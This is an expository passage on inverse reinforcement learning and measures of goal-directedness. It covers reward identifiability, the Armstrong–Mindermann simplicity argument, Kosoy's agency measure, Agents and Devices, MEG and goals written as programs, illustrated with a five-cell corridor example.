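A perfect planner's policy shows which action it prefers but not how strongly. An *entropy-regularised* agent reveals more. It maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, which is a measure of how random they are. It therefore takes every action sometimes, with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and continuing optimally, and *V*(*s*) is the value of being in *s*. Rawat and Rust explain that economists reach the same formula without assuming that anyone likes randomness. In their models people always choose the best option, but part of what makes it best is invisible to the observer.

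Even so, the policy doesn't determine the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider rewards that can depend on the action as well as the state. They prove that for any choice of values *v*(*s*), exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and gives the states those values:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

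*T* is the transition function. The corridor has 15 unknown rewards, one for each action in each cell. The policy provides only 10 independent numbers, since the three probabilities in each cell add up to 1, which leaves five unknowns. Setting every *v*(*s*) to 0 gives the reward λ log π(*a* | *s*), which describes an agent that ignores the future and prefers the actions it is more likely to take. This reward fits the policy perfectly but doesn't explain it, because it only restates the action probabilities.

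The ambiguity arises because an action can be attractive in itself or because of where it leads. Two agents with the same reward but different discount factors weigh these differently, so comparing them can separate immediate rewards from future ones. Observing the agents in different environments can do the same. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies determine the reward up to an added constant if the two decision problems are *value-distinguishing*. This means that whenever two functions *w* and *w̃* satisfy

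$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

for every state and action, at least one of them is constant. In other words, there is no way of shifting value between present and future that would go unnoticed in both problems.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that a computer can run. For *n* states, a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors must have rank 2*n* − 1. The paper shows that this condition is necessary and sufficient. When only the discount factors differ, a simpler matrix must have rank *n* − 1. The corridor passes this test, so one patient and one impatient agent would be enough to identify the reward there.

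The wall between cells 2 and 3 is much less informative. With the same discount factor in both corridors, the matrix has rank 6 instead of the required 9, so three unknowns remain besides the constant. The wall changes the result of only two moves, stepping right from cell 2 and stepping left from cell 3. Identifying the whole reward requires environments that differ in more places.

The theorem also requires that the agents share exactly the same reward and that the observer know λ, both discount factors and both sets of transition probabilities. The observer also needs accurate probabilities for actions that the agents rarely take. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two problems only just satisfy the condition, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

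If we know the reward depends only on the cell, a single noisy policy in the corridor is enough to infer it. Rolland and colleagues point out that this case requires the same rank test as the case with two discount factors. The lamp and staircase rewards both make stepping right the most likely action in cells 0 to 3, but with different probabilities, so the observer can tell them apart without building a wall.

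This relies heavily on the noise having the assumed form. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies agents that are still learning what to do. If the observer assumes only that the agent has "no regret", meaning that its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero, its behaviour in general reveals only the preferred action in each state. The paper derives error bounds for *Boltzmann-rational* learners, which choose actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their value. But it notes that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to know those values exactly, which is a strange assumption about an agent that is still learning.

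Some ambiguity remains however many agents are observed. Suppose the lamp moves by itself and the state includes its position. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward then cannot be identified, even up to a constant, because the agent has no influence on part of the state. An agent might receive a high reward whenever the lamp is in cell 2, wherever the agent itself is, and this would never affect its behaviour. Missing this part of the reward matters only if the agent is later given a way to move the lamp.

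### Taking a reward to a new environment

Economists often remove the remaining ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one "anchor" action in every state. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but give wrong predictions about new situations.

Suppose the true reward in the corridor is the lamp reward, with γ = 0.9, and an economist assumes that staying put is always worth 0. The reward function that then fits the policy gives 9 for pressing "right" in cell 3, −9 for pressing "left" in cell 4, and 0 for everything else. In the original corridor, this leads to exactly the same behaviour as the lamp reward, because the single reward for entering cell 4 is equivalent to all the later lamp rewards.

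If the left and right controls are swapped, an agent with the lamp reward still goes to cell 4 and stays there. An agent with the economist's reward presses "right" in cell 3, collects 9 and lands in cell 2. It then presses "left" to return to cell 3 and repeats this forever. The mistake was to reward pressing the button instead of arriving in cell 4. This was undetectable in the original corridor because pressing "right" in cell 3 always led to cell 4.

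*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general version of this for perfect, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised agents. If the transition probabilities change at all in the new environment, some rewards that fit the old policy equally well are as far apart as possible there, measured by how they rank policies. The same holds if the discount factor changes, provided the agent's actions have some effect. These are worst cases, and a method with a suitable inductive bias might avoid the bad rewards, but the policy alone doesn't guarantee this.

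An observer may not need the exact reward. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about new situations are the same for every reward that fits the behaviour. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly aims only for a reward that leads to approximately the same strategic behaviour as the true one. This weaker aim is useful, but in some games a single fixed pair of policies is not enough to achieve it.

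### When the planner is unknown

So far, the observer has known the agent's planner, which turns rewards into actions. But people make systematic mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens if the observer has to infer the planner as well. Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy under some planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns the observed policy. Experiments in more environments don't help, since a planner can ignore the reward in all of them.

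This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to act on another person's behalf. A helper's *regret* is how much less of the person's true reward its policy earns than the best policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy the helper follows, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

The bound is easy to prove if every reward function is as admissible as its negative. Let *D* be the largest possible regret, and suppose it occurs when someone follows the policy π′ under the reward *R*′. If the helper's regret under *R*′ is less than *D*/2, the helper earns over *D*/2 more than π′ does. Under −*R*′ the helper then earns over *D*/2 less than π′, so its regret there exceeds *D*/2. For example, if there are two options, worth 1 and −1, and the helper doesn't know which is which, tossing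 a coin gives the best worst-case result. The bound gives rewards that nobody has ever held the same standing as any others, so it describes a helper who knows nothing about the person's goals, whereas someone helping a friend usually knows something about them.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) reports a similar problem for agents that acquire information at a cost. A shopper who buys the more expensive of two kettles may prefer it, or may have found comparing them too much trouble. If the observer knows neither the shopper's preferences nor the cost of information, arbitrary combinations of the two can fit the shopper's choices.

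### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

A preference for simple explanations does not rule out contrived-looking ones, such as a planner that ignores its input. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *description length*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object in a given language. They give three "degenerate" explanations that fit any policy and are about as short as an explanation can be.

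| Planner | Reward | What it amounts to in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | The agent wants nothing and steps right by habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the policy's action, 0 for any other | The agent enjoys each step right for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the policy's action, 0 for any other | The agent hates each step right and always does what it hates |

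To see why these are short, take any planner *p* and reward *R* that fit the policy. A program that produces both can be extended to produce the policy by applying *p* to *R*. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three explanations in the table. If the additions take at most *c* bits, then

$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(p, R) + c,$$

where *K* is description length. This holds for every pair that fits, so no explanation can be more than *c* bits shorter than a degenerate one.

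Every explanation also has a sign-flipped version, which replaces *R* with −*R* and the planner with one that reverses the sign of any reward it receives before planning. The two changes cancel, so the policy stays the same. If the original explanation is that someone wants to reach the lamp and sometimes makes mistakes, the flipped one is that they want to avoid it and are extremely bad at doing so. The two negations add very little to the explanation's length, but a helper that adopted the flipped reward would work directly against the person.

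Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we would recognise as reasonable is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of human irrationality would have to specify the size of every such bias in every situation. People also disagree about what is rational, across cultures and within them, so a policy doesn't determine which choices count as mistakes. These are good reasons but not a proof, and the paper labels this part a conjecture.

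### How much depends on the language

Description length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" one. They call a language reasonable if the additions described above take at most *c* bits, for a *c* that seems intuitively small enough. They acknowledge that their result is false in some languages. One could design a language in which the program "0" produces the correct planner and reward, while every alternative requires a very long program.

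This objection doesn't save the appeal to simplicity. Ordinary languages can negate a function or wrap it in another in a line or two, so they easily meet the definition. Designing a language that doesn't requires already knowing the correct answer. The choice of basic words would then determine the answer, as with "green" and "grue".

A harder question is how close two lengths must be to count as comparable. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability with every extra bit, so a 20-bit difference makes the shorter explanation about a million times as probable. The original explanation could therefore be far more probable than its sign-flipped version, even though both are short. But this advantage might depend on things unrelated to what the person wants, such as whether the language has a built-in command for finding a maximum or a minimum, or whether programmers write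 rewards as gains or as costs.

The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. If someone's brain contained a separate planner and reward, the shortest program for their behaviour might consist of those two parts joined together, and marking the join would take few extra bits. The correct explanation would then be about as short as the degenerate ones, so simplicity would no longer count against it but still wouldn't single it out. An agent that runs `act(goal, world, state)` with the lamp goal in corridors of every length is plausibly such a case. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has replied that we should accept a goal only when it is simpler than the behaviour.

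Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time as well as length leaves the degenerate explanations nearly as simple as before. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner fails because each degenerate explanation has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex would exclude all three, but an explanation could still meet this requirement by using one degenerate explanation in some situations and another in the rest.

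### Adding normative assumptions

People infer each other's preferences all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. For example, we assume that someone who loses a game of chess was probably trying to win.

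A strong enough assumption about the goal lets researchers infer an agent's beliefs, rather than its goal, from its behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe how Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game, and placed some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs. This let them infer how players thought the direction of a serve would affect their chances of winning.

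Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking inside the agent. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She has a very strong hand, and she calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. These goals are opposites, yet both explain the call. Inspecting Alice's algorithm would distinguish them, because it would either estimate her chances of winning from the cards and call if they are high, or estimate them from Bob's behaviour and call if they are low.

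Reading the algorithm this way assumes that a variable called `P_win` represents the probability of winning. Someone decompiling a program also has to work out whether a variable's name matches what it represents, and a brain has no labelled variables.

Another approach is to learn the demonstrator's biases from data. Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner with machine learning, but Skalse and Abate report that they ran into significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two assumptions, both normative in their sense, that make learning the planner possible. Either the planner is close to noisily rational, or the learner first sees examples in which it knows the reward. The second assumption seems safer, but it requires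 someone to know what the demonstrators wanted in those examples.

### How wrong can the model of behaviour be?

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate analyse this for the three standard models. They ask whether the inferred reward is still equivalent to the true one when an algorithm assumes one model but the data come from another. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they make the same policies optimal or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

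Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised agents are easy to confuse. A Boltzmann-rational agent values each action as if it would choose perfectly from then on, while an entropy-regularised agent allows for its own future randomness. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a choice between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes. The entropy-regularised agent may be more likely to take the direct train because it allows for the chance of missing a connection.

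| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, provided the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong estimate of how noisy the agent is |
| Entropy-regularised | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on entropy |

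If we only want to know the best policy in the same environment, the Boltzmann model tolerates frequent and oddly distributed mistakes, as long as the best action remains the most likely one. This condition fails for a person who wants to lose weight but usually chooses ice cream, so we would infer from the model that they prefer ice cream.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. For example, someone with a discount factor of 0.4 would take one biscuit now over two on the next step, because the two are worth only 0.8 of a biscuit now. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.9 will conclude that this person values two biscuits less than about 1.11 times as much as one. Most methods also assume a constant discount factor, although behavioural research suggests that a hyperbolic curve better describes people's impatience.

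Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the models is robust to arbitrary small changes in the policy. For example, if an agent chooses one action 50.1% of the time and another 49.9%, a tiny change in these figures reverses its apparent preference.

In practice, improving the model still seems worthwhile. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), which tested many models from behavioural psychology. A wrong model could produce large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate.

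## Accepting a goal only when it is simpler than the behaviour

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so saying that an agent maximises one doesn't rule out any behaviour. For any policy π, we can define a utility that is 1 if the agent always does exactly what π prescribes, and 0 otherwise. Even a stone or a lookup table of random actions maximises a utility function defined this way. As Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), this works whatever the agent believes about its environment. Contrived beliefs can also make any policy optimal. If an agent is certain that any departure from π leads to disaster, its best option is to follow π.

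Armstrong and Mindermann concluded from constructions like these that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences. Kosoy disagrees, and proposes penalising utility functions for their length. A utility function that rewards following π has to contain π, so it is about as long as the policy it is supposed to explain. A genuine goal should be much shorter. For example, the rules that define a win in chess fit on a page, which is far shorter than a list of a grandmaster's replies to every position.

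### Kosoy's definition

Kosoy defines a policy π as having *goal-directed intelligence* of at least *g* if there are a prior ζ and a utility function *U* such that, for every policy π′,

$$\text{if}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi'}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi}[U], \quad\text{then}\quad C(\pi') \ge D(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + C(U) + g.$$

- The prior ζ represents the agent's beliefs, as probabilities over the environments it might be in.
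- 𝔼<sub>ζπ</sub>[*U*] is the average utility that π earns in environments drawn from ζ.
- *C* is complexity, measured in bits.
- ζ₀ is a standard prior that gives simple environments more probability than complicated ones.
- *D*(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far ζ departs from ζ₀, also in bits.

Any policy that serves the goal as well as π does must be at least *g* bits more complex than the goal and the beliefs together.

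Suppose the simplest policy that does as well as π has a complexity of 1,000, the prior has a complexity of 100 and the utility function has a complexity of 50. Then *g* is 1,000 − 100 − 50 = 850. If the utility function instead copies the policy, its complexity alone is about 1,000, and *g* is about zero, or about −100 if we keep the same prior.

The definition uses the simplest policy that does as well as π, rather than π itself, because a policy can be complicated in ways that don't help it achieve the goal. For example, making a chess program also flash a light in a random million-bit pattern makes it longer but no better at chess. A lookup table of random actions is very complex, but it also scores low because for any simple goal there is probably a simple policy that does just as well.

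One reader objected that a short wrapper turns any policy into a reward function, so the reward need never be much more complex than the policy. Kosoy replied that the reward must be much *less* complex than the policy, which a wrapped copy of the policy can't be.

Contrived beliefs are harder to exclude, and the formula seems to leave a loophole for them. The divergence penalises a prior for giving too little weight to possibilities that are likely under ζ₀, but not for adding a contrived one. Suppose a prior assigns 99.9% probability to any departure from π leading to disaster, and divides the remaining 0.1% as ζ₀ does. Its divergence is at most about 10 bits, however complicated π is, yet a policy that did as well as π under this prior would have to copy π closely. Kosoy's 2023 version closes the loophole by replacing the divergence with the length of the prior's description, which would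 have to include π.

### Why description length is not enough

If *C* is only description length, the definition breaks down whenever a program can compute the best policy for *U* and ζ. The phrase "the best policy for *U* and ζ" is then itself a description of that policy, and its length is

$$K(U) + K(\zeta) + c,$$

where *c* is the length of a general-purpose planner. The best policy does at least as well as any other, so no policy can have a level above about *c*. With 50 bits for the utility, 100 for the prior and 20 for the planner, the cheapest equally good policy could never exceed 170 bits, so the 1,000 in the example would be impossible.

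One repair is to count computation. Kosoy's *C* combines the length of a program with the time and memory needed to prepare the policy and to run it. For a trained system, preparation corresponds to training. Times enter as logarithms, so searching through 2ⁿ possibilities adds about as much to *C* as storing *n* bits. Suppose a puzzle is short to state and quick to check but has 2⁴⁰ possible answers, and the only way to find the right one is to try them all. Solving it adds about 40 bits to *C*, whether the policy searches for the answer or has it stored. If *C* measured only description length, the search would add almost nothing.

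The other repair is to use a prior that no program can compute. The Solomonoff prior is a mixture of all computable environments, in which each extra bit in an environment's program halves its weight. The mixture is not computable even though each environment in it is, so "the best policy for *U* and ζ" no longer describes a program that can be run. An agent that followed this policy would be AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI's level is infinite because no computable policy does as well.

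Kosoy's 2023 version, called the *algorithmic descriptive agency measure*, takes this second route:

$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U,M}\Big(\min_{\pi'} K(\pi') - K(U,M)\Big).$$

*M* is in effect a programming language, and it fixes the prior by determining which environments have short programs. The minimum is over policies that do at least as well as π. A computable policy's level is at most about its description length, so we can read the level as the number of bits in the policy that contribute to its agency. Using a different language to measure *K* changes the level by at most a constant.

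A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that this version may give low scores to some very capable agents. A program that approximates AIXI by brute force can be short even if its computing budget is enormous, because some huge numbers have short descriptions. It might pursue its goal extremely well, but its level would be little more than the combined length of its search procedure and the description of its budget. Kosoy accepted the point, called the version with unlimited computation a toy model, and said that a realistic one would have to count computation too.

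The corridor's policy is too simple to support a goal under any of these versions. There are 243 possible policies, so specifying one takes at most eight bits if the corridor is already known. Naming a target cell takes more than two of those bits, and saying what to do with it takes more. The number of bits left is smaller than the difference that switching programming languages could make. A policy for corridors of every length, with the lamp anywhere, is also too simple, because "walk towards the lamp" is hardly longer than "be at the lamp". Even if the agent's code contains the line `world.lamp`, walking to a lamp is too simple a behaviour to provide evidence for that goal.

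### Does a highly intelligent policy have only one goal?

Kosoy conjectured that a policy can't have a high level for two very different goals. More precisely, for any utility function *U*, prior ζ and small tolerance ε, if a policy's level is high enough for both (*U*, ζ) and a second pair of utility function and prior, then the best policy for the second pair falls at most ε short of the optimum when judged by *U* and ζ. If this is true, someone who adopted the second goal by mistake would do almost no harm.

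Kosoy later remarked that this formal statement was probably false, though another version might work. A reader separately objected that even if the conjecture held, two different utility functions could share the same best policy, so we still couldn't tell which was the agent's. Kosoy replied that the aim is to produce behaviour that serves the unknown utility function, which doesn't always require identifying it. This seems a fair answer as long as the helper faces the environments that the prior covers. That condition is less restrictive than it sounds, because the prior has to cover many environments, not just one like the corridor where we couldn't tell the lamp and staircase rewards apart.

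The 2023 agenda contains a simpler conjecture, which assumes that the observer knows the prior and that the policy is perfectly optimal for two computable utility functions. Under the conjecture, near any possible history, each function must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A commenter asked whether one could alter the utility of situations the agent always avoids, such as a Go position that a winning strategy never reaches. Kosoy agreed that this refutes the conjecture as stated. If we set the utility to 0, its lowest value, after some action the agent never takes, the agent has even less reason to take it, so its policy is still optimal. The two functions assign different utilities only if something forces the agent into the situation it had avoided, which a new environment might do.

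Another commenter constructed two utility functions that both reward an unbroken run of the same observation but value the length of the run differently. The commenter considers it natural to assume a prior under which repeating one particular action is the most likely way to produce such a run. Always taking that action is then optimal for both functions. This policy is trivially simple, so the example doesn't show that a highly intelligent policy can have two goals, and the commenter found it hard to construct an example that does. Kosoy has marked the conjecture as false but left open that other versions might be true. A later update to the agenda lists several new results, but none about this measure.

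Even if the conjecture is true, it might be of limited use to a helper. Kosoy points out that the helper can presumably infer the utility function accurately only when the agent's level is very high, but such an agent is already close to optimal and needs little help. For a less capable agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it better. Kosoy suggests giving the helper advantages the agent lacks, such as faster hardware.

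The definition also excludes the sign-flipped explanations from the previous section, in which an agent wants the opposite of what it achieves and is extremely bad at getting it. A goal supports a high level only if the policy serves it well, and almost any other policy would serve the flipped goal better. But this assumes that agents are good at getting what they want, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

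### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires is justified when it helps us predict what the system will do. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a Bayesian test. A *device* is a system that we describe directly by how it responds to inputs. An *agent* is one that we describe by what it is trying to achieve. The two descriptions begin with equal probability, and after observing some behaviour,

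$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

*M<sub>g</sub>* is the average probability of the observed behaviour over all the candidate agents, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. *M<sub>d</sub>* is the same average over the candidate devices.

A falling stone is clearly a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, can play at a high level by reacting only to the current position, without looking ahead. Describing its reactions would take a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

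Orseau and colleagues ran their experiments with a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices' moves depended on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. The agents headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The numbers in the table are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so lower numbers mean a better explanation.

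| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The gap in the second row gives odds of over 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The result in the fifth row depends on allowing agents to change goals. If each agent has to keep one goal throughout, its figure rises to 92.1 and the triangle counts as a device. The result in the fourth row depends on the list of goals, which didn't include avoiding walls.

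In the corridor example, the probability of an agent can depend heavily on which devices we consider. Suppose the devices are the 243 lookup tables, all equally likely, and the agents use the simple planner from the first section, with one possible goal for each of the five cells. If we observe the whole policy, one table in 243 fits and one goal in five fits, so the probability of an agent is about 98%. Now suppose the devices are instead the five residual programs that the planner produces, of the form "step right below cell *k*, step left above it, otherwise stay". One in five of these fits the same policy, so the probability drops to 50%.

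Allowing every program as a device doesn't separate agents from devices, for much the same reason that description length failed in Kosoy's definition. A program that contains a planner and a goal is also a device, so describing an agent as a device adds only the fixed length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises running time. But this prior doesn't penalise their agents for planning, so everything might look like an agent, and they propose compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of the goal.

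### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure the *degree* to which a goal predicts a policy. Given a utility function, they consider every level of success an agent could have, from the worst possible to the best, and find the most random policy that achieves each level. They then pick whichever of these policies best predicts the observed one. The score, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, is the improvement over guessing at random:

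$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\hat\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\Big)\Big].$$

Here π̂ ranges over the most random policies, *n* is the number of actions available, and the sum is over the agent's decisions.

In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and makes one move. If it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%, and its average log probability is −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always moves away gets the same score, because MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, whether the mouse succeeds or fails. The researchers mention that one could give the mouse that moves away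 a negative score instead.

MEG avoids the triviality objection without measuring complexity. Its utility function can depend only on chosen variables, such as the agent's position, and these exclude the agent's actions. If actions were allowed, every deterministic policy could get the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful. An agent can also get a low score because the chosen variables leave out what it cares about.

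In the corridor, MEG gives nearly the opposite answer to Kosoy's definition. With the lamp reward, stepping right is the only optimal action of the three available in cells 0 to 3, so each step adds log 3, or about 1.10, to the score. A random walker would seldom reach the lamp so directly, even though walking there may be easy. The staircase reward makes the same actions optimal and gets the same score, so a high score shows that the agent is pursuing something, but not which of the two rewards it is pursuing.

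MEG can also fail to distinguish a goal from the means to it. Suppose an agent walks to the lamp in order to read, and its movements affect its reading only through where it ends up. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, in cases like this, the agent scores at least as high for goal-directedness towards its position as towards reading. The difference doesn't matter for predicting the agent's next walk, but it does if someone is about to give the agent a torch, because an agent that wants to read may then no longer need to go to the lamp.

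The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top row, and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. In the first experiment, the researchers made a policy increasingly random. Its score for the true reward fell from 2.4 with 10% random actions to 0.2 with 50%. When the researchers used a neural network to find the best-fitting utility function, the score fell from 26.1 to 2.9.

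In the second experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured a policy that was optimal for each size.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted the policy much better than one that rewarded them all. With four squares, the best-scoring goal was narrower than the reward the policy was optimal for. An observer who adopted that goal might see no point in going to the other squares, even if someone blocked the nearest ones. In the first row, the search found a utility function that scored lower than the true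 reward, probably because such searches can miss the best answer.

MEG also measures only how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations that occur. In CoinRun's training levels, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" would have predicted much the same moves. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such goals could be separated by changing the environment and observing what the agent does, as Kenton and colleagues do in *Discovering Agents*. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) also proposes interventions, to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with a mechanism that stores them. MacDermott and colleagues also suggest reverse-engineering the algorithm inside a neural network to find out which variables it is trying to influence.

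## Inferring goals written as programs from a few demonstrations

Orseau and colleagues could only test for goals on a fixed list, which left out even simple ones such as avoiding walls. One way to allow many more goals is to write them in a small programming language whose grammar combines simple goals into complicated ones. Each goal is then a program that takes a record of behaviour and returns a score.

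### Turning a game into a program

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, asked people to invent goals of their own. Participants explored a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and made up a single-player game with a scoring system. The researchers translated 98 of these games by hand into a language based on PDDL, which programmers use to describe planning problems. A game of throwing balls into a bin looks roughly like this:

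```
(preference ball_in_bin
  (exists (?b - ball  ?h - hexagonal_bin)
    (then
      (once (agent_holds ?b))
      (hold (and (not (agent_holds ?b)) (in_motion ?b)))
      (once (and (not (in_motion ?b)) (in ?h ?b))))))

(scoring (count ball_in_bin))
```

The variable `?b` stands for any ball and `?h` for any hexagonal bin. `then` requires the three conditions to occur in order with no gaps. A `once` condition must be true at a single moment, while a `hold` condition must stay true until the next condition is met. The player gets a point each time the whole sequence occurs. A program can also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends.

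Translation can change the goal slightly. Since `hold` has no minimum duration, a player could also score by placing a ball gently in the bin, which the inventor of a throwing game probably didn't intend. The preprint *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) compares the translations with recordings of participants playing their own games. Of the 98 participants, 86 satisfied at least one part of their program and 56 satisfied every part. This check can reveal a translation that is too strict, but not one that is too loose.

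### Which programs look like human goals?

The grammar allows many programs that nobody would choose as a goal, such as putting a bin inside a ball. Davidson and colleagues therefore trained a *fitness function* to recognise human-like games. It describes a game *g* by 89 features φ(*g*), including its length, whether any conditions are redundant, and how many of them players had ever satisfied. The score is a weighted sum:

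$$f(g) = \theta \cdot \varphi(g).$$

To learn the weights θ, the researchers made 1,024 corrupted copies of each human game by deleting a random part and using the grammar to fill the gap at random. They then adjusted the weights so that the real games scored higher than the corrupted ones. The trained ranking for FlashFill worked in a similar way, but it ranked programs that already fitted a user's examples, whereas the fitness function ranks goals before anyone has seen any behaviour.

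A search procedure then altered and recombined programs, keeping the fittest one it found in each of 2,000 categories. The human games fell into only 47 categories. A hundred people rated games from 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from. A generated game is "matched" if its category contains a human game and "unmatched" if it doesn't.

| | Human | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
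| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

None of the differences between human and matched games was statistically significant. But the raters agreed very little with each other, which makes real differences hard to detect. The unmatched games did clearly worse on three of these four measures, even though the researchers had left out the ten with the lowest fitness. Among the unmatched games, fitter ones got higher ratings for human-likeness, so the fitness function was still informative.

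Davidson and colleagues suggest that goal programs could provide a prior for inferring goals from behaviour. A prior based on this fitness function would favour ordinary goals, so an observer using it would need more evidence to recognise an unusual one. The function gave its highest scores to simple throwing games, which were common among the 98 games, and raters found games with higher fitness less creative.

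### Bayes' rule for goals

*Inverse planning* means working backwards from behaviour to the goal that a planner would have needed to produce it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as a model of how people understand each other's actions. For a goal *g* and behaviour *b*, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(g \mid b) = \frac{P(g)\,P(b \mid g)}{\sum_{g'} P(g')\,P(b \mid g')}.$$

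*P*(*g*) is the prior probability of the goal, and *P*(*b* | *g*) is the probability that an agent with that goal would behave this way. The denominator makes the probabilities of all the candidate goals add up to 1.

Suppose the corridor agent wants to be either at the lamp (prior 30%) or at the right-hand end (prior 70%). It takes the best action for its goal 90% of the time and each of the other two actions 5% of the time. In the five-cell corridor, with the lamp in cell 4, it starts in cell 2, steps right twice and stays. Both goals give this behaviour a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729, so the goals' probabilities stay at 30% and 70%. They wouldn't change much however long we watched the agent in this corridor.

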